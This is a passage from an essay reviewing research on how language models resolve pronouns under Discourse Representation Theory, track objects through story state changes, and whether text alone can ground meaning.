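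Zhu and Frank conclude that the language models don't register the second "a dog" as a new dog. In DRT, every indefinite phrase introduces a new referent, even if the noun has occurred before. The models might instead not know that "the dog" requires there to be only one. Zhu and Frank reject this explanation because the models preferred "the dog is" to "the dogs are" when there was one dog. But that preference shows only that the models know "the dogs" requires more than one, which is how Zhu and Frank themselves classify the comparison. Their follow-up experiment is better evidence against the explanation. Accuracy rose significantly when they changed the context to "Mark owns a different dog", and the extra word shouldn't help a model that accepts "the dog" for any number of dogs.

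The language models also favoured "The dog is very cute" when the context mentioned the dog's owner last. The results in *LIEDER* show that people share this sensitivity to distance on most items, although its introduction says they don't. Zhu and Frank found the same effect when they reanalysed Schuster and Linzen's data, and it may explain part of GPT-2's and GPT-3's inconsistency.

### "Every" and "if"

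These experiments covered few of the structures that affect accessibility. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues added "every", "if", "whenever", double negation and "or". They distinguish three levels of understanding: the lexical level, which concerns word meanings; the sentence level, which concerns truth conditions; and the discourse level, where a reader combines successive sentences into one representation. They place natural language inference at the sentence level because it compares two sentences without combining them.

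Their dataset has 9,816 sentences. They tested four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also recruited 104 people to read pairs of short texts and choose the more acceptable one in each. They kept the results of the 85 who passed an attention check.

"He dreamed of the harvest" can follow "A farmer worked in the field" but not "Every farmer worked in the field". Simply comparing its probability after the two contexts would be too lenient, according to Zhu and colleagues, because "he" is fine after "every farmer" within the same sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". With "every", splitting this sentence in two should therefore do more harm than it does with "a". Their measure, a difference of differences, requires that

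p(a, one sentence) − p(a, two sentences) < p(every, one sentence) − p(every, two sentences).

Here are some invented numbers, much larger than real sentence probabilities:

| | One sentence | Two sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Every farmer, language model 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Every farmer, language model 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose both language models have the numbers in the top row for "a farmer". Both would pass the simple test, since 0.01 is less than 0.04. Only language model 1 would pass the stricter test, because language model 2 gives every continuation of "every farmer" a low probability and the sentence boundary makes no extra difference.

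The Llama models met this condition for about 75% of the items with "every". The two OpenAI models scored lower but still above chance, and people scored close to 100%.

DRT predicts that "It is a big one" can follow "John owns a donkey, and he beats it" but not the conditional "If John owns a donkey, he beats it". By this standard, the language models scored near 100% on such items, while people scored lower, though above chance.

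The gap widened when the continuation began with "he", as in "He also feeds it". DRT allows "he" here but not "it", whose antecedent is inside the conditional. The language models again favoured the version without "if", as DRT predicts, but people preferred the version with "if".

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people were telescoping, which means interpreting a new sentence as if it were still inside the earlier "if" or "every". The linguist Craige Roberts described this in 1989. "He also feeds it" then means that John feeds any donkey he owns, and the DRS becomes

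[x : John(x), [y : donkey(y), owns(x, y)] ⇒ [ : beats(x, y), feeds(x, y)]].

The donkey's referent is accessible in the right-hand box, so the pronoun there can refer to the donkey. The pronouns in "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one" can be interpreted in the same way, because hearers treat the second sentence as part of the right-hand box. DRT can represent this reading, but its basic procedure adds each new sentence to the outermost box and doesn't predict when hearers will put it somewhere else.

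Zhu and colleagues also mention that people tend to interpret "he" as referring to the subject of the previous sentence. This tendency can't explain the preference for "if", because John is the subject in both versions. A forced choice shows only which text people liked better, so some may have found both slightly odd.

### "In fact" and "either"

For negation, Zhu and colleagues compared the probability of "It was just away on the meadow" after three contexts:

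- The farmer owned a cow.
- The farmer didn't own a cow.
- It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow.

All six language models gave the continuation a higher probability after "owned" than after "didn't own", and people had the same preference. But three of the six did poorly on the double negation, and the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters gave the continuation a higher probability after the single negation. People found this comparison harder too, but they reliably preferred the continuation after the double negation.

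Perhaps the language models could interpret the double negation but gave its continuation a low probability because the wording is rare and complicated. To test this, Zhu and colleagues began the continuation with "in fact". This improved most models' results on double negation, but all six now gave the continuation a higher probability after "didn't own" than after "owned". People's preferences stayed the same.

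"In fact" doesn't change what "it" can refer to, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the language models depend on particular words. But the reversal may have little to do with the pronoun. By their description, they added up the surprisal of every word in the continuation, including "in fact":

surprisal(in fact, it was away) = surprisal(in fact) + surprisal(it was away | in fact).

"In fact" often introduces a correction or a stronger claim, and it may be more likely after a negative sentence. If that effect is large enough, the comparison of total probabilities can reverse even when the language model still gives "it was away" a lower probability after "didn't own". Measuring only the words after "in fact" would separate the two effects.

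For "or", both halves of the text changed, so Zhu and colleagues scored whole sentences. Their measure, SLOR, is

SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − Σ log pᵤ(w)) / |s|,

where p(s) is the probability of the sentence, pᵤ(w) is how common each word is on its own, and |s| is the number of tokens. It corrects for length and for rare words. In the table, the text on the left should be better than the one on the right.

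| Should be better | Should be worse | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden. | There was no manuscript, and it was hidden. | prefer the left | nearly always prefer the left |
| Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden. | Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden. | prefer the left | nearly always prefer the left |
| There was no manuscript, or it was hidden. | There was no manuscript, and it was hidden. | prefer the left | near chance |
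| There was no manuscript, or it was hidden. | Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden. | no clear preference | prefer the right |

"Either" doesn't affect which referents are available, but it clearly affected the scores. One reason may be that it makes a later "or" much easier to predict, and SLOR doesn't correct for this effect. The fairest comparison is between the two texts that contain "either", and the language models did very well on it.

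Zhu and colleagues say the language models relied on particular words, whereas people were sensitive to structure. The results for "or" don't support such a sharp contrast. People preferred the good text to "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden" when both texts had "either", but showed no clear preference when the good text lacked it. So the word affected people's preferences too, though it never led them to prefer the wrong text.

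### When the theory is wrong

Basic DRT wrongly blocks the pronoun after a double negation, as in the earlier example of the red car. The text about the cow becomes

[x, z? : farmer(x), ¬[ : ¬[y : cow(y), owned(x, y)]], away(z)],

and y is two boxes too deep for z to pick up. Gotham, in *Double Negation, Excluded Middle and Accessibility in Dynamic Semantics*, shows that Dynamic Predicate Logic has the same problem, because a double negation passes on no new value for "it" to pick up.

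Double Negation DRT deals with the related problem of "or" in the same way. "A or B" is equivalent to "if not A, then B", so if A is "there was no manuscript", then "not A" is a double negation. Cancelling the two negations turns the text about the manuscript into "If there was a manuscript, it was hidden", an ordinary donkey sentence with an accessible referent.

Zhu and colleagues had already allowed for these exceptions in their expected answers. But on "He also feeds it" they followed the theory, and by that standard the language models were right and people were wrong. A test of whether language models understand pronouns as people do has to use people's judgments as the standard, and the theory only to suggest which texts to try.

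Those judgments also help reveal bad test items. In Schuster and Linzen's first experiment, many people accepted "It is very noisy at night" after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat". They seem to have taken the noise as a reason for the doubt. A language model that did the same wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake.

The theory is still a good guide to many simple cases. Schmitz, Winkowski and colleagues, in *Semantic accessibility and interference in pronoun resolution*, tracked people's eye movements as they read texts of up to three sentences. Some theories of memory predict that a reader who reaches "she" will briefly consider any earlier phrase that matches it, even one that can't be its antecedent, such as "no girl". Accessibility affected reading from early on, and almost all the evidence indicated that readers ruled out the inaccessible phrases, though there was weak evidence of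 one possible exception.

Recent theories try to cover both the simple cases and the exceptions. In *Anaphoric accessibility with flat update*, Hofmann proposes that "a bathroom" always introduces a referent available to later sentences, even under "not". The theory records the possible worlds in which the referent exists. A pronoun can refer to it only if it exists in every world in which the pronoun is interpreted. Suppose the hearer doesn't know whether a house has a bathroom upstairs (w₁) or no bathroom at all (w₂). The referent exists only in w₁.

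| Text | Where "it" is interpreted | Does the pronoun work? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no bathroom. It is upstairs. | w₂ | no |
| It's not true that there is no bathroom. It is upstairs. | w₁ | yes |
| Either there is no bathroom, or it is upstairs. | w₁ | yes |
| There is no bathroom. It would be easier to find. | w₁ | yes |

In the last text, "would" refers back to the worlds where there is a bathroom. Hofmann points out that theories like Double Negation DRT can't explain this text, because they make a referent available only if the thing it stands for exists.

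Keshet and Abney (2024), in *Intensional anaphora*, propose that the description behind a pronoun must fit someone or something in every world the speaker considers possible. Suppose five people are running for mayor, and someone who hasn't seen the news says, "There might already be a winner." The speaker can't go on with "She is a woman", even if only one candidate has a real chance and everyone knows who she is. That candidate exists in every world the speaker considers possible, but in some of them nobody has won yet, so the description "winner of the election" fits no one. The proposal also explains why "There must be some sort of animal in the shed" can continue with "It's making quite a racket", since "must" commits the speaker to there being an animal.

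The example is an objection to earlier work by Matthew Stone, which Hofmann extends. It may not apply to Hofmann's version, where the winner's referent would exist only in worlds with a winner. Either way, pairs with "might" and "must" would be useful tests for language models. The pairs contain no "not", so a model couldn't pass simply by avoiding "it" after negation.

### Explicit knowledge in current systems

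The language models in these three studies were small or old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the newest Llama models that Zhu and colleagues tested are from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Their mistakes with double negation are therefore weak evidence about the systems people use now. Larger models don't necessarily do better, since larger Llama 2 models did worse on one comparison in *LIEDER*. An experimenter who can't see a current system's probabilities could still give it the same forced choices that the 85 people made.

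*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) tests current systems, but not on whether they respect the limits on pronouns. It put 236 open questions about language, logic and literature, collected from 11 specialists, to 17 language models. Human experts scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with a specialist's ideal answer. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, 72.3% of the maximum, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%.

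The 17 language models averaged 38.9% on formal semantics and 42.3% on dynamic semantics. Foster and colleagues don't report each model's scores in these categories, so the best models may have done much better. The averages include two base models, which weren't trained further to answer questions and scored below 3% overall. Without them, the average for dynamic semantics could be as high as 48%.

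That category has only eight questions, and its name is misleading for at least one of them, which asks what the phrase "in sexless marriages" attaches to. The formal semantics questions are just as varied. One asks for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". Claude Fable 5 returned a blank answer and got no points. When Foster and colleagues tried reworded versions of the question, safety filters blocked every answer, so the zero isn't evidence of what Fable knows about semantics.

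LALA mostly tests whether a language model can explain language, which is different from reading it well. In one item, a speaker announces a long backstory and the other person replies, "Drop the lore man." DeepSeek R1 interpreted this to mean that the listener didn't want the backstory, and Gemini interpreted it as an invitation to tell it. Either could be right, but full credit required describing both readings. In a real conversation, a good listener might choose one reading without noticing the other.

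A model may also be able to interpret pronouns without being able to explain how they work. Most of the language models in the pronoun studies were base models too, and would probably do badly on LALA, yet they nearly always distinguished "owned a cow" from "didn't own a cow". The people in those studies didn't need to know any semantic theory for the task either. Foster and colleagues conclude that base models have little of the linguistic competence their benchmark assesses. That conclusion is fair if competence means writing an expert's answer, but it doesn't extend to interpreting a pronoun.

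Some current systems can do advanced work with semantic theory. In *Co-Linguistics*, Chemla, Spector and colleagues (2026) describe using OpenAI's Codex to improve Benjamin Spector's new theory of pronouns. The theory allowed "There isn't a bathroom or it is upstairs" but not the reverse order, "Either it is upstairs, or there isn't a bathroom", which people also accept. Spector's group had found this hard to fix without losing the theory's correct predictions. With Codex, they developed a version of part of the theory that allows both orders and seems no more complex. They call their results provisional because someone still has to check that the formal version matches the intended meaning of the original theory.

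Chemla and colleagues would still rely on people to judge the test sentences. The examples that decide between theories are often ones that hardly anyone writes, so a language model's training text gives the least evidence about them.

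## How language models keep track of objects in a story

To follow a story, a reader has to keep track of how things change as well as which things a pronoun can refer to. For example, a donkey may be in the stable in one sentence and at the market in the next. In dynamic theories, each sentence updates the information that the reader brings to the next one. A language model might do the same, or it might wait until a question comes up and then search the earlier text.

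### Beakers and boxes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked inside two older language models, BART and T5, for a representation of the situation that is updated as the text goes on. They compared this to the simplest parts of DRT, a set of entities and the changing facts about them. In one experiment, each text described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. For example, if the first beaker holds one unit of green, and someone pours in three units of red and mixes them, it ends up with four units of brown. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that had first described it. The probe gave the correct contents for about 75% of the beakers, but got all seven right at most 14% of the time.

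In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) showed that most of the probe's 75% accuracy came from easy cases. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents. Many others were empty, which an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals regardless of what the beaker held before. These two groups made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right about 86.8% of them, but only 3.1% of the rest.

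Li and colleagues also found evidence that the activations affect what the language model writes. They ran T5 on two texts that each empty a different beaker, then combined the activations so that they should represent both beakers as empty. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75% made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. This is good evidence that T5 uses the information, but an empty beaker is one of the easy cases. BART and T5 also read the whole text in both directions before writing anything, so the activations at a beaker's first description can already reflect a much later instruction. The probe could therefore succeed even if neither network updates a state sentence by sentence.

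Kim and Schuster designed a harder test, inspired partly by Winograd's blocks world. A text describes seven boxes and what is in them, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The language model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Here is a shortened item with the correct state after each step:

| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
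|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | book | apple | brain | – |
| Move the book into Box 2. | – | apple, book | brain | – |
| Put the bell into Box 4. | – | apple, book | brain, bell | – |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5. | – | apple, book | – | bell, brain |

A reader who kept track of the boxes while reading would always know their current contents. No single sentence states everything in Box 2 at the end, because the opening description mentions the apple and a later operation adds the book.

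GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. A version of GPT-3.5 did better and was still right more than 25% of the time when seven operations had affected the box. OpenAI had trained it on code as well as ordinary text, and programs also have variables whose values change. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared other language models on the same task and again found that training on code helped.

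### Stories about tidying a room

Test items about numbered boxes read more like programs than stories, and most people would want pen and paper to solve them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) used more natural texts and also tested people. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer and moves the coin to a basket that also holds a wallet. She then puts the wallet in the box, and the question is where the coin is.

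The stories had five levels of complexity, ranging from one object in one place to four objects and four places. Drożdż and Heilbron tested 48 people on the first four levels. In the explicit task, people named the object's final location. In the implicit task, they chose between two continuations, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. To test language models on the implicit task, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two continuations.

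People's accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% at the fourth level in the explicit task, and from 89.0% to 76.0% in the implicit task. The harder stories were also longer, but accuracy did not depend significantly on how recently the text had mentioned the object, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to keep track of. The accuracy figures may be a little high, because Drożdż and Heilbron left out anyone who scored below 50% on a task.

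Larger language models did better. In the Pythia family, accuracy on the implicit task rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron put human-level performance at 410 million parameters, far fewer than studies of the boxes task had suggested. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level.

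A language model could do well by guessing that keys are usually in drawers, whatever the story says. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words such as "kel", or with unlikely things such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, so the models were using what the story said, not just general knowledge about where things belong.

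However, a language model can answer with a simple method that doesn't require keeping a running state. In the example stories, the right answer is always the last place the text gives for the object. The model only has to find the last sentence in which the coin moves and copy "basket", ignoring the pen and the wallet. The made-up words don't rule out this method, because searching for "kel" works as well as searching for "key".

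The comparison with people is also uneven. People had up to 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to read and answer the question, so they had to rely on memory. A language model still has every word of the story available when it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and said they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread it.

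### How a language model finds the right object

Language models retrieve information from earlier text using components called attention heads. An attention head compares the activations at the current token with those at earlier tokens and copies information from the ones that match. In most current language models, it cannot use information from later tokens.

To find the right information, the network has to record what belongs with what. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A question about Bob should lead to Bangkok, although the text also mentions France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models mark the members of a pair with matching signals, called binding IDs. For the kth pair, the activations are approximately

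activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)
activation at the country = g(country) + c(k),

where b(k) and c(k) are the markers for that pair. To answer the question, the network finds the country whose marker matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping only the markers on the two countries. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 3%, because the model now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the markers on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes made in place of the swap had almost no effect on accuracy.

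A marker of this kind does part of the job of a discourse referent. In the DRS

[x, y : Alice(x), lives-in(x, Paris), Bob(y), lives-in(y, Bangkok)],

the letter x shows which facts are about the same person, and the letter itself has no content. But these texts contain no "not", "if" or "every", so the experiment doesn't show whether the markers respect anything like accessibility.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), researchers traced the lookup through Llama-7B. They used a version of the boxes task with no operations. Suppose the text begins "The apple is in Box F", lists six more boxes and ends "Box F contains the". The lookup has four steps:

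1. At the F in the opening description, some attention heads collect information about that part of the text, including its position in the list.
2. At the F in the question, other heads look back to the earlier F and copy the position.
3. Another group of heads carries the position to the last word, "the".
4. A final group uses the position to find "apple" and make it a likely next word.

When the researchers kept only 72 attention heads and replaced the output of all the others with average values, the network's accuracy stayed at 66%. With random sets of 72 heads, the network got almost nothing right.

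A related experiment shows that the network first retrieves a position and only later the word at that position. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories about two people who each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In another, the correct answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations from the last token of the tea story to the same point in the coffee story.

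When the researchers replaced activations after layer 56, the answer changed to tea, as it should if the activations already contained the word "tea". When they replaced activations between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer. At that stage, the activations apparently contained something like "the first drink", which the network then looked up in the coffee story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that training would lead to this arrangement because the network processes the story before it receives the question, so it is useful to store information in a form that is easy to find later, whatever the question is.

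Position alone works poorly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models combine it with two other signals. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The researchers inserted activations from another text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and which asks about Ann. Each signal then points to a different answer in the original text:

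| What the inserted signal specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| the second pair | jam |
| the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| the word "pie" | pie |

In a test with 20 groups of three things each, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the other two signals mattered more. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three signals in one formula, its predictions had 95% agreement with the models' next-word probabilities.

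### When the contents of the boxes change

None of these lookup experiments involved moving or removing an object. Tang, Zhao and colleagues added these operations in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

If a language model updates a running state, its activations at the end of a text should reveal where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict which box, if any, each object was in, and another to predict only whether each object was in the queried box, such as Box 1 in the prompt "Box 1 contains the". Both sets used the activations at the last word of the prompt. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for the queried box were right nearly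 90% of the time.

Precision and recall are more informative than the 90%, since most objects in a text are not in the queried box and a probe could score well by usually predicting "no". When the probe for the queried box predicted that an object was there, it was right 57% of the time, and it found 63% of the objects that were there. Tang and colleagues also put probes at the box numbers inside the operations, to test whether the language model works out a box's new contents as soon as something changes. Those probes had a precision of only 13% and a recall of 29%, compared with 15% and 51% for the 70B model.

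The network doesn't seem to work through the operations in order from layer to layer, either. If it did, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but Tang and colleagues found both in roughly the same layers. They conclude that the language model gathers all the relevant information at once, and only after the input shows which box the question is about.

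When an object is put in a box, the language model tracks it through a process much like the lookup that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues traced. Removal is harder to explain, since the object is still in the text and the model has to avoid naming it. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object leaves a kind of tag on it. The tag later makes the model less likely to name the object, even when the question is about a different box.

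The researchers used probes to locate the tag and found information about the removal in the activations at both the object and the box number. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, but erasing it at the object made the language model name the removed object again, so the model uses the information at the object. The tag means "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is no longer in Box 2". In the original boxes task, no object appears in more than one box, so a language model could answer every question correctly without connecting the removal to a box.

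### Three texts where the tag goes wrong

Tang and colleagues worked out where a tag like this should cause mistakes, and wrote 300 test items of each kind:

- The hat is in Box 3. The instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat. Box 3 still contains the hat, but the tag should make the language model leave it out.
- There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. The instruction is to remove the pill from Box 0. The tag should make the language model leave out the pill in Box 3 as well.
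- The peach is in Box 1. The instructions are to remove it and then put it in Box 0. If the tag remains in force, the language model should leave the peach out of Box 0.

The table shows how often each language model wrongly left out the object, and how often it named the object once the researchers had erased the tag. The figures for erasing cover only items the model had got wrong, and use whichever layer worked best.

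| Text | 13B: left out | 70B: left out | 13B: fixed by erasing | 70B: fixed by erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat that isn't in Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two pills | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Peach put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The researchers could predict these mistakes from the network's activations. Erasing the tag fixed most of the mistakes with the hat and the pills, so the tag probably caused them.

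But the texts about the hat and the pills are odd for people too. "Remove the hat from Box 0" presupposes that Box 0 contains a hat. A hearer who knows that the hat is in Box 3 may decide that the speaker got the number wrong and wants that hat removed. In that case, omitting it from the contents of Box 3 is reasonable. The items with two pills use "the pill" for both. Under van der Sandt's account of presupposition, the hearer should link the second "the pill" to the first, which would put one pill in two boxes. "A pill" and "another pill" would have been clearer. In Zhu and Frank's experiments, changing "a dog" to "a different dog" also helped language models distinguish two dogs.

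The text about the peach has neither problem, and the 70B model got it wrong only 1% of the time. So the 70B model made nearly all its mistakes on texts that might confuse people as well. Tang and colleagues didn't test people on those texts, so it is unclear how many of the answers should count as mistakes. The 13B model did fail on the peach text, but the tag is at most part of the explanation, since erasing it fixed only 24% of the failures. Tang and colleagues point out that this text also requires the model to take account of the order of the operations. The 50% figure for the 70B model is weak evidence because it is based on only a few items.

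### Whether there is a running state after all

The 70B model's success with the peach shows that a removal tag doesn't always determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the model keeps a running state. "Put the peach in Box 0" is the last sentence about the peach, so a search that favours the latest mention would also give the right answer.

The low scores of the probes for all boxes are not conclusive either. These probes read the activations at a single token, but a language model can use information from the whole text, so the contents of all seven boxes need not be stored in one place. Li and colleagues had found the information about a beaker mainly at the words that described it, and the state of the boxes could similarly be spread over dozens of tokens. The probes inside the operations address part of this objection, but each of them still read one token at a time. They were also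 linear, so they would miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

A more powerful probe could combine several tokens, but it might then compute the answer itself. A large enough probe, given every sentence in the text, could learn to do the boxes task even if the language model had not. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) accounts for this with a method that reconstructs the state after every sentence of a story and distinguishes between what a decoder can read in one sentence's activations and what it gets by combining several sentences.

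Another limitation is that Tang and colleagues mostly studied language models that were doing badly at the task, with no solved examples in the prompt. When one operation had affected the queried box, CodeLlama-13B got the contents completely right only 13% of the time, even leaving out empty boxes, and the 70B model scored 29%. These scores are low partly because a prompt ending in "contains the" leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. With two solved examples, the 70B model scored 91%. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem in most of their experiments by keeping only texts where the first object named was correct. They also found signs of the removal tag in most of the language models they tested with solved examples. But one effect of position in CodeLlama-13B largely disappeared when the prompt included examples, so a language model may use a somewhat different method when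 it performs well.

The language models in this study also had to answer immediately. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next word. If it can write out its reasoning, it can list the contents of the boxes after every operation and use that list for the next one. Tang and colleagues suggest that this also helps because the information then has to last over only a short stretch of text. The written list is a running state that anyone can read. Their conclusion about searching on demand therefore applies to answers without written reasoning, and many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer.

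### What a DRS would predict

A DRS keeps the condition that the apple was in Box 0 and adds an event in which someone moved it. It doesn't list what each box contains now, so the reader still has to work out where the apple is from the events. DRT doesn't require the reader to do this before a question comes up. Searching on demand is therefore compatible with the theory, as long as the reader has stored the right information.

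The text about the pills shows what the right information would be. With two referents for the pills and one for the removal, the DRS is roughly

[x, y, e : pill(x), in(x, Box 0), pill(y), in(y, Box 3), remove(e), theme(e, x), from(e, Box 0)].

The removal affects only x, so y, the pill in Box 3, is still there. A tag on the word "pill" doesn't record which pill the speaker meant or which box it came from. A language model with something like this DRS would get the text right once the wording made it clear that there were two pills, but a model with the tag instead should still tend to leave out the second one.

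If a language model keeps a running state, meaning an up-to-date record of what is in every box, that state should exist before the question is asked and be the same for any question. Suppose researchers found where the model represented the apple's location and changed it from Box 0 to Box 1. The answers to "Where is the apple?", "What is in Box 1?" and "Is Box 0 empty?" should then all change together. If the model instead searches separately for each answer, the answers may contradict each other. For example, it might say that the hat is in Box 3 when asked about the hat, but leave it out when asked what is in Box 3. Neither study tested this, because Drożdż and Heilbron asked only where an object was, and Tang and colleagues asked only what was in a box.

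An instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5" would also help distinguish a reader who keeps a running state from one who searches the text on demand. It doesn't name the objects, so searching for "apple" won't find it. The first reader already knows what is in Box 2 and can move it all at once. The second has to discover that the contents of Box 5 came from Box 2, then work out what Box 2 contained at that moment, which takes longer with every such instruction.

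Kim and Schuster included instructions like this in one version of their task. GPT-3.5 did better than their random baseline when few operations had affected a box, but its performance fell towards that baseline as the number grew. The smaller T5, which they trained on the task, was nearly perfect on the ordinary version. On the version with these instructions, almost all its mistakes involved instructions that depended on a box's current contents. Both results fit a model that searches on demand better than one that keeps a running state, though a running state that sometimes goes wrong would also get worse with every update.

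Tang and colleagues found no step-by-step updating, and they suspect this is partly because all their instructions named the objects. When the objects are named, a language model benefits little from working out a box's contents in advance. Repeating their probes on texts that refer only to "the contents of Box 2" would show whether a model does this when the task requires it.

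## Whether text alone can supply meaning

A language model may keep perfect track of a donkey in a story and still have no connection to any actual donkey. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus on the sea floor that taps a cable to listen in on two people's messages. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) sums up the scenario as the question of whether the octopus could learn to play the part of one of the speakers without any experience of life on land.

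Following the summary in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the argument runs like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns only from form, the observable marks of language.
3. Form alone gives no access to that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

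If meaning is a connection to the world, the octopus unsurprisingly lacks it. Bender and Koller also made the bolder claim that the octopus could not even imitate someone who has it. It might manage small talk, but it could not help a speaker with an unfamiliar practical problem. This is a prediction about behaviour, and language models have given reason to doubt it. In 2021 they were still often incoherent, but Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it might be premature to conclude that future models could never understand language.

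### A DRS has the same problem

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) raised similar objections to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The written answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and SHRDLU was one of the programs he had in mind. Harnad asked how symbols could be about things and not just connected to other symbols. A person who knew no Chinese could look up words in an all-Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any of them meant.

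DRT doesn't escape this objection. In a logical model, the interpretation function I specifies which individuals in the set D each predicate holds of. The theorist supplies this function, and nothing in a DRS determines it. The small world with Pedro's donkey could just as well be a world of numbers:

| | Farm | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| D | {Pedro, Juan, Platero} | {1, 2, 3} |
| I(farmer) | {Pedro, Juan} | {1, 2} |
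| I(donkey) | {Platero} | {3} |
| I(grey) | {Platero} | {3} |
| I(owns) | {⟨Pedro, Platero⟩} | {⟨1, 3⟩} |

Any DRS that uses only these predicates is either true in both logical models or false in both. Entailments don't distinguish the models either, because an entailment must hold in every logical model. A program could therefore draw all the right inferences about donkeys even if nothing in it determined whether "donkey" stood for donkeys or for the number 3. Using WordNet senses as predicates, as the Parallel Meaning Bank does, only replaces one symbol with another. In this respect, a DRS in a computer is no better grounded than a vector in a language model. LUNAR's table did depend on real moon rocks, but only because people had analysed the rocks and recorded the results.

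### Kamp's anchors

Kamp dealt with this gap in 1990, in work on beliefs and desires. Many logicians treat a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. But "It is raining" and "If it is not raining, 37 is not prime" are true in the same worlds, because 37 is prime in every world. Someone can still believe that it is raining without ever thinking about 37. Kamp concluded that beliefs involve structured representations. He then had to explain how such a representation could be about a particular thing.

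His answer was that a discourse referent can have two anchors. The internal anchor is a description under which the person thinks of the thing, and the external anchor connects the referent to the thing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is holding a cup, believes that it contains coffee and wants the coffee to be still warm:

- Internal anchor for x: [x : cup(x), hold(i, x)]
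- Belief: [y : contains(x, y), coffee(y)]
- Desire: [ : warm(y)]
- External anchor: ⟨x, c⟩

Here i is the person and c is the actual cup. Two people with identical cups could have the same internal anchor, belief and desire, but their external anchors would differ.

A computer file cannot contain the external anchor ⟨x, c⟩, because c is the cup itself. The file can contain only a name for the cup, and that name would need its own anchor. To implement the external anchor, a system needs a physical connection that makes its information about x depend on that particular cup. In people, sight and touch provide this connection, and memory keeps x attached to the same cup while it is out of sight. A robot could use a camera and object-tracking software. DRT specifies what an anchor connects but not how the connection works. Anchors also apply only to individuals, so predicates such as "cup" and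 "warm" still depend on the interpretation function.

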